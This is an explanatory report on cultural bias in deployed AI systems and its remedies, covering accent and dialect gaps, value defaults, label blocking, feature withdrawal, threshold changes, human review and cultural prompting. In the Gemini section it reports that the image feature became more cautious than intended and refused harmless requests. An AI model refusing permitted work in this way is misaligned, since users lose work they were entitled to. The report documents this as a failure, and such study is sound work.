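# Remedies for Systemic Cultural Bias in Deployed AI Systems

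## What is cultural bias in a deployed AI system, and when is it systemic?

Cultural bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a consistent tendency to favour, or work better for, some cultures' values, knowledge, customs or ways of speaking. A system is deployed once people outside the laboratory rely on it, as with a chatbot on a council's website or a program that ranks job applicants. Many of these systems use a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write, translate and assess text. Speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, often provide the text that a language model processes.

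The people disadvantaged by cultural bias can be a majority. *Should LLMs Like Generate How Users Talk* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers use Standard American English, and that the others get more failures and more stereotyped answers as a result.

Voice assistants for British banking customers are one example. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) compared several speech recognisers across four accent groups by word error rate, roughly the share of words a recogniser gets wrong. When one of them, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, received audio in chunks, its error rate was 22.2% on Scottish speech and about 13% on each of the other accents. When it received whole recordings, its error rate on Scottish speech was 11.4%, in line with the other accents. The model can evidently handle Scottish speech, and most of the gap appeared with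 the chunked set-up. That set-up suits a live assistant that has to answer quickly, but a customer in Glasgow can use only the set-up the bank has chosen.

### Four forms

Worse service for an accent or dialect, as in the Scottish case, is the easiest form to measure because there is a correct transcript to compare against. Service also differs between languages. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding, OpenAI's gpt-audio-mini scored 95.88 on English and 24 on Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. The best models have closed some of these gaps but not others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 on English, Afrikaans and Estonian, and 74.88 on Amharic.

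A second form is missing knowledge. According to the news site ForkLog, an AI assistant run by Derby City Council in the English Midlands failed to understand a local radio host who used the common local words "mardy" (sulky) and "duck" (dear) on air.

A model's default values are harder to see. Suppose a user in Lagos asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after a parent, and the answer assumes that the career comes first. The model has applied a value that many people hold and many others do not. Researchers look for such defaults by asking a model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of nationally representative samples.

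The last form concerns customs where no answer is wrong. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) removed any mention of a country from 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure, and offered models four answers to each, all of them normal somewhere. For each culture, they divided the number of times a model chose its answer by the number of times that answer was offered, then scaled the results to add up to 100%. An even share among the 12 cultures would be 8.3%. Averaged over six models, the share was 18.2% for British answers and 17.0% for American answers, but only 3.0% each for answers from Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria.

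An even share is a debatable yardstick because it gives Assam, an Indian state, the same share as China and counts West Java separately from Indonesia, which includes it. But weighting by population would only make the British share look more excessive, so the main finding does not depend on that choice.

### Race, dialect and adaptation to the user

Cultural bias overlaps with racial bias, and much of the best evidence involves both. Researchers have studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE) more closely than most dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) separates overt bias against AAVE, where the prompt labels the speaker's dialect or identity, from covert bias, where the wording is the only cue. In the covert case, a model that rates an AAVE sentence as less intelligent than its standard English equivalent might be reacting to the writer's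 presumed race, the dialect's low prestige, or both.

Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to separate these. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties: Standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models then rated the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing over half a million scores. Including two Nigerian varieties was clever because they differ in prestige while the writer's presumed origin stays much the same.

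Other work tests dialect and appearance separately. DW's *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (2025) reports tests in which models read texts in standard German or in one of seven German dialects, including Bavarian, and attached stereotypes to the dialect speakers in nearly all cases. Race is unlikely to explain that result. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical native recordings with different faces, in English and in Korean, so any change in the model's rating of the speaker's language had to come from the face. The two biases can evidently occur separately, and a remedy for one may not affect the other.

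Caste is an example of why the distinction matters in practice. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) tested eight popular models in conversations about race and caste, and seven produced significant amounts of biased text, particularly about caste. A developer who checked only the categories familiar in the United States would have missed the caste bias, which was worse.

A model can treat users differently without being biased. If a user mentions living in Ethiopia, for example, it is appropriate for the model to suggest an Ethiopian dish. Arora and colleagues define bias as the leaning that remains when no instruction or context indicates a culture. An accent can also be useful context. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) tested models with spoken questions about particular countries, using synthetic speech, and Qwen's accuracy was 2.8% higher with an Indonesian accent and 3.6% higher with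 a Japanese accent than with standard English. This is likely because accented English appears alongside local names and topics in the training data, but the same kind of association could also carry a stereotype.

A workable test is whether treating a person differently helps with what they asked for. A model passes if it uses someone's accent to identify the right public holiday, but fails if it lowers their mark for "clarity" in a job interview because of that accent. The test is harder to apply when a model imitates its user. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) warns that systems which adapt in this way risk appropriating speech styles that belong to particular minorities, and Oh and colleagues dispute the assumption that a model should copy its user's grammar at all. A user may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

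### The stages of a deployed system

Remedies differ mainly in which part of a system they act on, so the parts need names. One example of a system is a tool that transcribes spoken job interviews and scores the answers, of the kind Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes. The developer is the company that makes the model. A deployer uses the model in a product or a decision. In this example, the software vendor and the employer are both deployers.

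The developer first pretrains the model on a huge body of text, adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the text well. Much of that text comes from the web, where English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* Languages and cultures with plenty of usable training data are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. Even some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers are scarce online.

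Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. People write sample answers and rate the model's own. Since nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, developers often use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers automatically. The main model is then trained to produce answers that score well. If the raters mistook an ordinary Nigerian phrase for an error, the reward model can give it low scores across a huge number of answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as recordings of Scottish speakers. Developers fine-tune during post-training, and deployers sometimes do it later.

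After training, the deployer writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the user adds requests. Cultural prompting means telling the model, in either place, which country or culture to answer for. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. The product built around the model and filters includes choices such as whether to process recordings whole or in chunks, and whether an applicant may type instead of speaking.

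The last stage is the institution that acts on the output. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports on an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed biased recommendations when given them. The experiment tested racial bias. People probably also defer to recommendations biased by accent or dialect, though the experiment did not test that.

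| Stage | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Chooses and gathers the text | Can only pick another model | No control |
| Post-training | Sets the examples and ratings | Can fine-tune if the developer permits it or the weights are public | Can sometimes rate answers |
| Instructions | May set defaults | Writes the standing instructions | Can state a country or preference |
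| Filters | Supplies some | Adds and adjusts others | No control |
| Product | Limits what the model can accept | Designs it | Can change the settings on offer |
| Institution | Can set terms of use | Decides how much the output counts | Can contest a decision where a route exists |

This table may not include the job applicant. In the interview example, the recruiter is the user, and the applicant, who bears the consequences of the error, cannot see or edit the instructions.

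### Two senses of "systemic"

Cultural bias is systemic when it comes from more than one faulty part. A single system can have systemic bias if the bias arises at several of its stages. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) traced the treatment of English dialects through the development of language models and found it unequal in how models split text into pieces, learn from it, reward it and respond to it. Yang mainly compares African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with Standard American English, so race is also involved, and some details don't apply to other dialects. For example, AAVE text broke into more pieces than its standard equivalent, while Indian and Singaporean English broke into fewer.

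In the other sense, bias is systemic when many systems share it. All six models in the *DiSCo* tests leaned towards Britain and the United States, though they came from six different developers in two countries. A deployer who switched from one of these models to another would still have found the bias. Arora and colleagues attribute the pattern to imbalance in the training data, which is plausible, though they did not retrain a model to check.

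Bias can also spread through algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on one model or vendor, so its errors fall on the same people everywhere. The best-documented example concerns race and comes from a Stanford-led study of assessments from pymetrics, a hiring platform. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reported that roughly 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced had they passed at the rate of the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits had looked at outcomes in aggregate and detected no significant racial disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* calls the wider danger "systemic rejection", meaning that an applicant whom the tool marks down for one employer may also be marked down for the next. These figures don't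 measure bias against accents or customs, but shared purchasing can spread that bias too, since a speech recogniser that mishears Scots will mishear them for every bank that installs it the same way.

These two senses call for different repairs, and neither is well served by a local fix, a change confined to one product, output, group or stage. A systemic fix changes the shared data, models, tests, incentives or decision-making that keep producing the bias. Local fixes can still be worth making. If the added delay is acceptable, the bank can help its Scottish customers the same day it stops chunking its audio.

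### Fixing a system and repairing harm

Every fix, local or systemic, changes only the system's future behavior. People it has already harmed need a separate remedy, which depends on the type of harm. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, benefit or service. Representational harm demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington (2024) made this distinction when presenting a study of AI in hiring. She said that, beyond discrimination against applicants, the bias shapes how people perceive race, gender and society.

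One output can do both kinds of harm. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba found that GPT-4, now an old model, rewrote Nigerian English towards foreign norms and rated it less professional, citing local features as "errors". The test used only four text samples, each in two versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This harm is representational because it demeans a legitimate variety of English. If a broadcaster used those ratings to choose its newsreaders, some of them would also lose work.

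Redress is what an institution does for people already harmed, such as correcting a decision, paying compensation, apologising or giving an assurance that the harm won't be repeated. An allocative harm at least leaves a decision that someone can reopen, though redress may still be difficult. If the owner of pymetrics corrected its assessments tomorrow, future applicants would benefit, but nothing would change for the people behind the 29,000 missing recommendations. Those people would also be hard to identify, because the figure comes from the gap between two selection rates rather than a list of wrongly rejected applicants. An employer that wanted to make amends would have to go back to the individual records, if it had kept them, or offer something to everyone the tool had turned away.

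## What can be switched off, blocked or overridden at once?

Reopening old decisions and retraining a model take time, but within hours or days a developer or deployer can withdraw a feature, block a label or topic, rewrite users' requests before the model receives them, change the score at which the system acts, or send cases to a person. These measures change what goes into the model or what happens to its output, but they don't alter its weights, so the model itself stays as biased as it was.

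The best-documented examples concern race, sometimes along with sex and age. The same controls exist for bias against a dialect or a custom, but their drawbacks can be quite different.

### Blocking a label

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

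Eight years later, the New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) described a test of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. Apple Photos had much the same gap.

A label block filters the output, so the model still makes its guess but users never see it. Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, appeared to work this way. When the reporters showed it a gorilla, it offered no name but brought up photos of other gorillas.

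The block did not fix the cause. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few staff to try the feature before launch. The block also didn't protect other Google products. Years later, in internal testing, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company rushed to fix the problem before customers had access. Google says it has since diversified its image data. That may well have worked, but Photos users can't tell while the block hides the result.

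This harm was racial, and most people lost very little from the block, since few search their photos for gorillas. Blocking a cultural topic could deprive people of much more. If a chatbot gave demeaning answers about caste and its deployer blocked the subject, a student from an oppressed caste could no longer ask it about the law on caste discrimination.

### Withdrawing the feature

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photo previews. The model had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where people look first, and the software centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the crop kept a lighter-skinned person and cut out a darker-skinned one. Twitter had tested the system for bias before launch, and its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* calls the failure to publish that test an oversight.

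Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then ran a much larger test for the company. They took photos of celebrities, joined two from different groups side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An even-handed model would pick each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the departures from that half:

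| Comparison | Group favoured | Departure from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 points |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 points |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points |

The model picked a white woman over a Black woman about 57% of the time. This bias was modest, but the software always cropped around the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score could remove a person from the preview. Everyone who shared the same photo got the same crop.

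The cause was less clear. Yee and colleagues suspected contrast, because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. When they scored the photos separately instead of joining them, the preference among men switched to Black men. A Twitter user's earlier trial on plain white backgrounds had also shown a preference for Black faces. The researchers treat this explanation as speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

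Twitter's researchers considered several ways to keep the cropping model. Choosing at random among the high-scoring points would crop the same photo differently each time. Averaging the points could centre the preview on the empty space between two people. Letting users choose the point would work, but would take some effort for every photo. The researchers recommended removing the model, and in May 2021 Twitter began showing standard-sized photos in full to everyone on its iOS and Android apps. Twitter reasoned that even a model with equal rates across groups would take away people's choice about how they appear.

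Withdrawal is the most complete emergency measure, because nothing remains to produce the biased output. In some places a regulator can order it. Twitter could withdraw its automatic photo crop because showing the whole photo was a good substitute, but about eight months passed between the complaints and the general release of uncropped photos. Twitter's test of the crop covered only race and gender. Withdrawing a culturally biased system also depends on whether a substitute exists. A bank whose voice assistant mishears Scottish customers can switch it off if those customers can type or reach a member of staff instead. A clinic with no human interpreter for a patient's language would find it much harder to give up a flawed translation tool.

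### Correcting every request

Rewriting changes a user's request before the model receives it. For example, when a user asks for a picture of a wedding, a separate program adds "with guests from several cultures". The user never sees the added words. The model keeps its old associations, so its usual default returns whenever the program misses a case. Users can also name a culture in their own request, which has limits too, but they can delete what they typed.

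Google's Gemini app is the best-known case of a blanket correction going wrong. Google attributes the failure to tuning (adjusting the feature's behaviour during development) and does not mention rewriting. Either method can fail this way if it applies one rule to every request.

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained for the company that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range would be inaccurate. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024),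 the results included Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people.

About three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024) and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. In late August 2024, Google began to restore images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers. For about six months, nobody could use Gemini to picture a Black teacher in a classroom, one of Raghavan's examples of a request it should have followed.

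Google was trying to solve a real problem, because an image model that shows one kind of person by default leaves everyone else out. Its mistake was to treat variety as right everywhere. The controversy was mainly about race, but the case applies almost directly to culture, because the tuning did not account for place and period. A rule that put guests from five continents at every wedding would misrepresent a wedding in an Assamese village, just as a British default would.

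### Moving the threshold

Many systems give each case a score and act only when the score passes a threshold, which can be changed with one setting. A recent British case shows what changing the threshold can achieve, though it concerns bias by race, sex and age rather than culture.

British police compare pictures of unknown suspects, often from security cameras, with about 19 million photos taken in custody. The software returns the faces that score above the similarity threshold, and a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the police algorithm by comparing photos of 401 recruited people with roughly 180,000 custody images. In the table, "Found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. "False" is the share of searches for people not in the database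 that returned anyone.

| Threshold | Found, Black | Found, White | False, Black | False, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts false matches for Black people by almost nine-tenths. But the White rate falls even faster, so the Black rate goes from about four times the White rate to more than 100 times. A threshold change can therefore reduce false matches for every group and still make the remaining ones more unequal. At 0.85 both gaps nearly vanish. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but a gap opens in true matches. Group averages also hide large differences within a group. At 0.80, the false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

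*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%.

That drop is far steeper than one would expect from the laboratory's figures for true matches. Some of the lost results were presumably false matches, but others may have been true, since a blurred still from a camera will score lower than the good-quality photos in the test. To justify going back, the police needed to know how many real leads they lost under the fairer setting. The 56% and 14% don't show this because they count true and false matches together.

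Meanwhile, the model itself had not been fixed. The police were using version 5.5 of the software when the vendor had reached 5.9, and the vendor told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Information Commissioner's Office complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem until late 2025. In March 2026 the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in a written parliamentary answer, *Police* (2026), that a replacement algorithm could run without statistically significant bias, but police had not yet tested it in operation.

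A deployer can change the threshold on an interview-scoring tool just as easily, but raising it works against applicants, who need a high score, whereas a missed match does a suspect no harm. If the tool already gives lower scores to people with a particular accent, a higher threshold will usually exclude more of them.

### Sending cases to a person

The British government's main defence of the police system is human review. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and police must find other evidence before acting. Review changes what police do with the output, but it doesn't change the algorithm, which still determines which faces the officers see.

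The safeguard has not always worked. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury after an automated match. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. Those officers had accepted the match. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that some had acted without making enough further enquiries.

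This fits the hiring experiment in which people followed biased recommendations and made choices they would not have made alone. Review is a better check when the reviewer forms a view before seeing the model's answer, for example by listening to an interview before reading its score. The choice of reviewer also matters for cultural bias, because someone who doesn't know Nigerian English may mistake its phrases for errors, as the model did.

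### The case for stopping first

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the gorilla incident, still defends the block. She told The New York Times that people rarely need to label a gorilla, while a wrong label perpetuates a vicious stereotype. With billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to somebody. Google gives the same reason for keeping the block. This reasoning is convincing for Photos, at least at the start, because letting the insults continue while engineers gathered better data would have been indefensible.

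But Mitchell supported removing the label "at least for a while", and it was still missing eight years later. By 2023, Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple could already tell primates from people and were just afraid of the headlines if they made a mistake. Once the offensive output has gone, the company has little reason to finish the repair, and it risks bad publicity if it tests the repair in public.

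Gemini's pause was different because Google called it temporary from the start and many users could see what was missing. If a deployer blocks a topic or language used mainly by a small cultural group, hardly anyone else will notice, so the group has little leverage and the block can easily become permanent. The simplest protection is for the deployer to announce, on the day of the block, who is responsible for the repair and what test result will lift the block.

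## How far does telling the model about the user's culture go?

Cultural prompting changes the answer only where a user types something like "I live in Jordan" or a deployer adds the country to the standing instructions, whereas blocking a topic removes it for every user. Prompting also works when the developer keeps the model's weights private. But the prompt can't supply knowledge about Jordan that the model didn't learn in training.

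### The original test

An early trial of this idea used GPT-3 and five countries, and the model still misrepresented local values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, then proposed cultural prompting as a general remedy and tested it on five GPT models. The journal PNAS Nexus published the study in 2024. The test works like this:

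1. Take ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which put the same questions to representative samples in many countries. One asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.
2. Use people's answers to place 107 countries and territories on a map. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.
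3. Ask the model the same questions as "an average human being" to find its default position.
4. Ask again for each country, this time as an average human being born and living there.
5. Measure how far the model is from the country's people. If the model is at (x, y) and the people are at (a, b), the distance is √((x − a)² + (y − b)²).

By default, all five models were close to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Cultural prompting cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and territories, GPT-4 closer to 78%, GPT-3 closer to 80% and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81%. Those percentages count any improvement, however small. GPT-3's average distance, for example, fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

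The average also hides some large failures. These are GPT-4o's distances:

| Country or territory | Default | With cultural prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's default was already very close to the Finnish average, so almost any change would have moved it further away. Naming Finland in the prompt left the model about as far from Finns as it had been from the average country without a country prompt. A deployer who names the country in every user's prompt would therefore help users in Jordan but make the model a worse match for users in Finland.

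Later tests showed the same unevenness. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured distance on Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Prompting cut the total distance by about 14% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4, but increased it by 38% for Llama 3.1, which had started closest of the eight models. Across all models, prompts for India reduced the distance by 22%, while prompts for France increased it by 14% and prompts for Iran by about 4%.

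Better wording may help. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated Tao's test on five models with public weights, then used software to search for better prompts. The software proposes new wordings and keeps those that reduce the distance on the map. Its prompts beat the handwritten ones in most settings. But the search minimises the same distance that the test measures, so a deployer should check a tuned prompt on ordinary work before relying on it.

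### What newer models do with a country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 countries and seven languages. It compared four prompts: the question alone in the local language, "I am from [country]", "Answer as if you are from [country]", and a request to predict how someone from that country would answer.

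The researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the real spread of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a plain English question, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much of that distance each prompt removed. A negative number means the model moved further from the country's real answers.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | Prediction |
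|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction removed about a fifth of the gap between its answers and those of a country's people. Telling it where the user came from, which is what most people would type, removed about 2%. Part of the gap can never close, because the model gives one answer while a country's people give many. Gemini's score may be less reliable because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions.

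The small effect that telling the model "I am from Jordan" has on its answer isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who mentions their country and then asks whether religion matters may not want the local majority's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much the answer should change.

Prediction prompts helped most for countries including Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. The models were best at large, familiar contrasts, especially in religion, and much weaker on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

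Using a regional model did not solve the problem. Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic, moved slightly away from Arab respondents' answers when asked for predictions (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved closer (0.114). But Jais is a small model, so this result doesn't show that regional training is useless.

Survey answers also differ from the advice people seek. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested models on personal dilemmas and found that their advice favoured individualist values even for users from more collectivist societies. A user in Lagos who is deciding between a job abroad and caring for a parent could mention Lagos and still get advice that puts the career first.

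### Everyday choices

*DiSCo*, the test by Arora and colleagues that found a British and American default, also measured how well prompts can shift it. One of its 304 questions asks what people usually have for breakfast and offers eggs (labelled as the US answer), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (UK). The researchers put each question to six models with four levels of context:

| What the model received | What it chose |
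|---|---|
| The question alone | UK and US answers took 35% of choices between them, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria 3% each |
| The user's location | The local answer in 43–57% of runs, against 25% by chance |
| The location and a request for a "locally appropriate" choice | The local answer in 50–66% of runs |
| A fact about each of the four answers, but no location | Almost the same as with the question alone |

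Location clearly helps, but even with the added request the models missed the local answer in at least a third of runs. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, missed it in half. Some of these misses are probably harmless. For example, porridge counts as the West Javan breakfast, but many people in Britain eat it too, so suggesting it to a British user is hardly a mistake.

The facts that eggs are popular in the US and soy milk is traditional in China don't indicate where the user is, so they give a model no particular reason to change its choice. Arora and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the last row as evidence that the default is too deep for facts to change.

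Their most worrying claim is that prompting widens inequality. They compared four high-resource cultures (the UK, the US, China and South Korea) with three low-resource ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). When the prompt included the location and the request, the reported gap grew in all six models, from about 0.10–0.12 to 0.15–0.19. The gap can grow even when everyone benefits. For example, if one group's success rate rises from 40% to 70% and another's from 10% to 30%, the gap grows from 30 points to 40.

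However, the reported figures use two different scales. The default figures are shares of all choices, divided among 12 cultures, so they average 8.3%. The figures after prompting only make sense as success rates, meaning how often the model picked the local answer, and these averaged 60%. Each question offered answers from four of the 12 cultures, so multiplying a default share by three gives the approximate chance that the model picked a culture's answer when it was available. On that common scale, the gap shrinks:

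| Chance of getting the local answer | High-resource cultures | Low-resource cultures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | about 41% | about 11% | about 30 points |
| Location and request | about 65% | about 48% | about 17 points |

When the prompt gave the user's location and asked for something local, northern Nigeria's chance of getting the local answer rose from about 9% to 41%. Prompting therefore seems to have helped the worst-served cultures most, which fits the large gains for Jordan and Egypt in the values tests. The worst-served cultures were still well behind the others.

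### What should the default be?

The even split that *DiSCo* uses as its standard would work poorly in a product. If a user in Addis Ababa asked for a breakfast idea without giving a location, an even split among 12 cultures would produce the Ethiopian answer about one time in 12. The model would do better to ask where the user is, or to say that breakfast varies and give several examples. *DiSCo* can't give credit for either response because the model has to return a single letter. Many deployers also know roughly where their users are. Derby City Council, for example, can reasonably assume that people using its assistant are in Derby.

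Values are harder because surveys can show whose views a model resembles, but choosing the default also takes a moral judgement. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) argues that developers should reduce the bias towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, but that the values common there can also support equality and human rights. A default that moved towards the world average on women's rights might be more representative and still be worse for many of the women using it.

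### Switching the language

In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, writing in the user's own language made almost no difference to how well Gemini matched local opinion, and it moved the other three models slightly away from it. One problem with using language to signal a culture is that a language rarely belongs to just one. Arabic speakers in Morocco and Jordan can differ a good deal, and many people have to work in English without wanting to sound American.

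The language a user writes in changes a model's answers, sometimes on serious matters. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave models the same information about a friend's depression in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. People show a similar difference, so the models may have learned a real cultural pattern, but a bilingual user would not know that the choice of language had affected the advice.

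When the language of a prompt changes a model's answers, the change doesn't reliably match what speakers of that language believe. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. It compared those shifts with survey data for 16 languages and found no significant match on any of 11 topics. With so few languages, the test could easily have missed a weak match.

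### Debate between cultural personas

In another approach, one model argues from several cultural viewpoints before it answers. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives copies of a model five personas: Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian. Each persona answers the question, reads the other four answers and revises its own to bring out what they share. A final step merges the five revised answers into one. This takes 11 model calls instead of the usual one.

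The researchers tested the method on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, and counted the answers that AI judges considered free of any cultural leaning. For GPT-4o in English, the average across eight judges rose from 47.6% to 57.6%, and the figure from a voting panel of AI judges with cultural personas rose from 69% to 86%. The Chinese prompts had mostly replaced a Western leaning with an East Asian one. Ordinary answers in Chinese leaned towards East Asia in 38% or more of cases, and debate cut this to about 20%.

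These results depend heavily on the judge. One judge rated 99% of GPT-4o's ordinary English answers free of bias, while another rated 10% of the same answers that way. The panel is more consistent, but it breaks ties in favour of "no bias", and its cultural personas resemble the ones that wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues also ran each question only once. More debate didn't reliably help. With a single judge, the unbiased share rose from 53% after one round to 80% after two, then fell to 64% after three.

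The personas also carry a risk, because a 30-year-old public health worker in Nairobi represents all of Africa and a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam represents the West. The method suits a general question from an unknown user, where an answer that mentions Jordanian mansaf and Kenyan ugali is better than one that mentions only roast chicken. It helps much less when the user has already said where they live.

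### Supplying local documents

Unlike these prompts, retrieval-augmented generation gives the model new knowledge. Software searches a document collection or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and a deployer can correct a document much faster than a developer can retrain a model.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) is a Google study that gave small models, now old, cultural information from either a web search or the researchers' own collection of facts. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid without either source, but with a web search it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Search raised Gemini's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. With the researchers' collection,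 accuracy was 62.9% at best, mainly because the collection lacked many of the facts needed. Much of its material was also about the United States, including a quarter of the entries from one source.

Search can also increase stereotyping. In another test, the model read that a person is "a fighter" and had to choose the person's nationality or say that it was unsure, which was the only correct answer. With access to web pages, which contain clichés as well as facts, Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often than it did without search.

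The extra knowledge didn't make the writing feel more local, either. Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories set in their own country, and neither search nor the collection of facts made a significant difference. Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise a story instead of telling one, which lowered its ratings.

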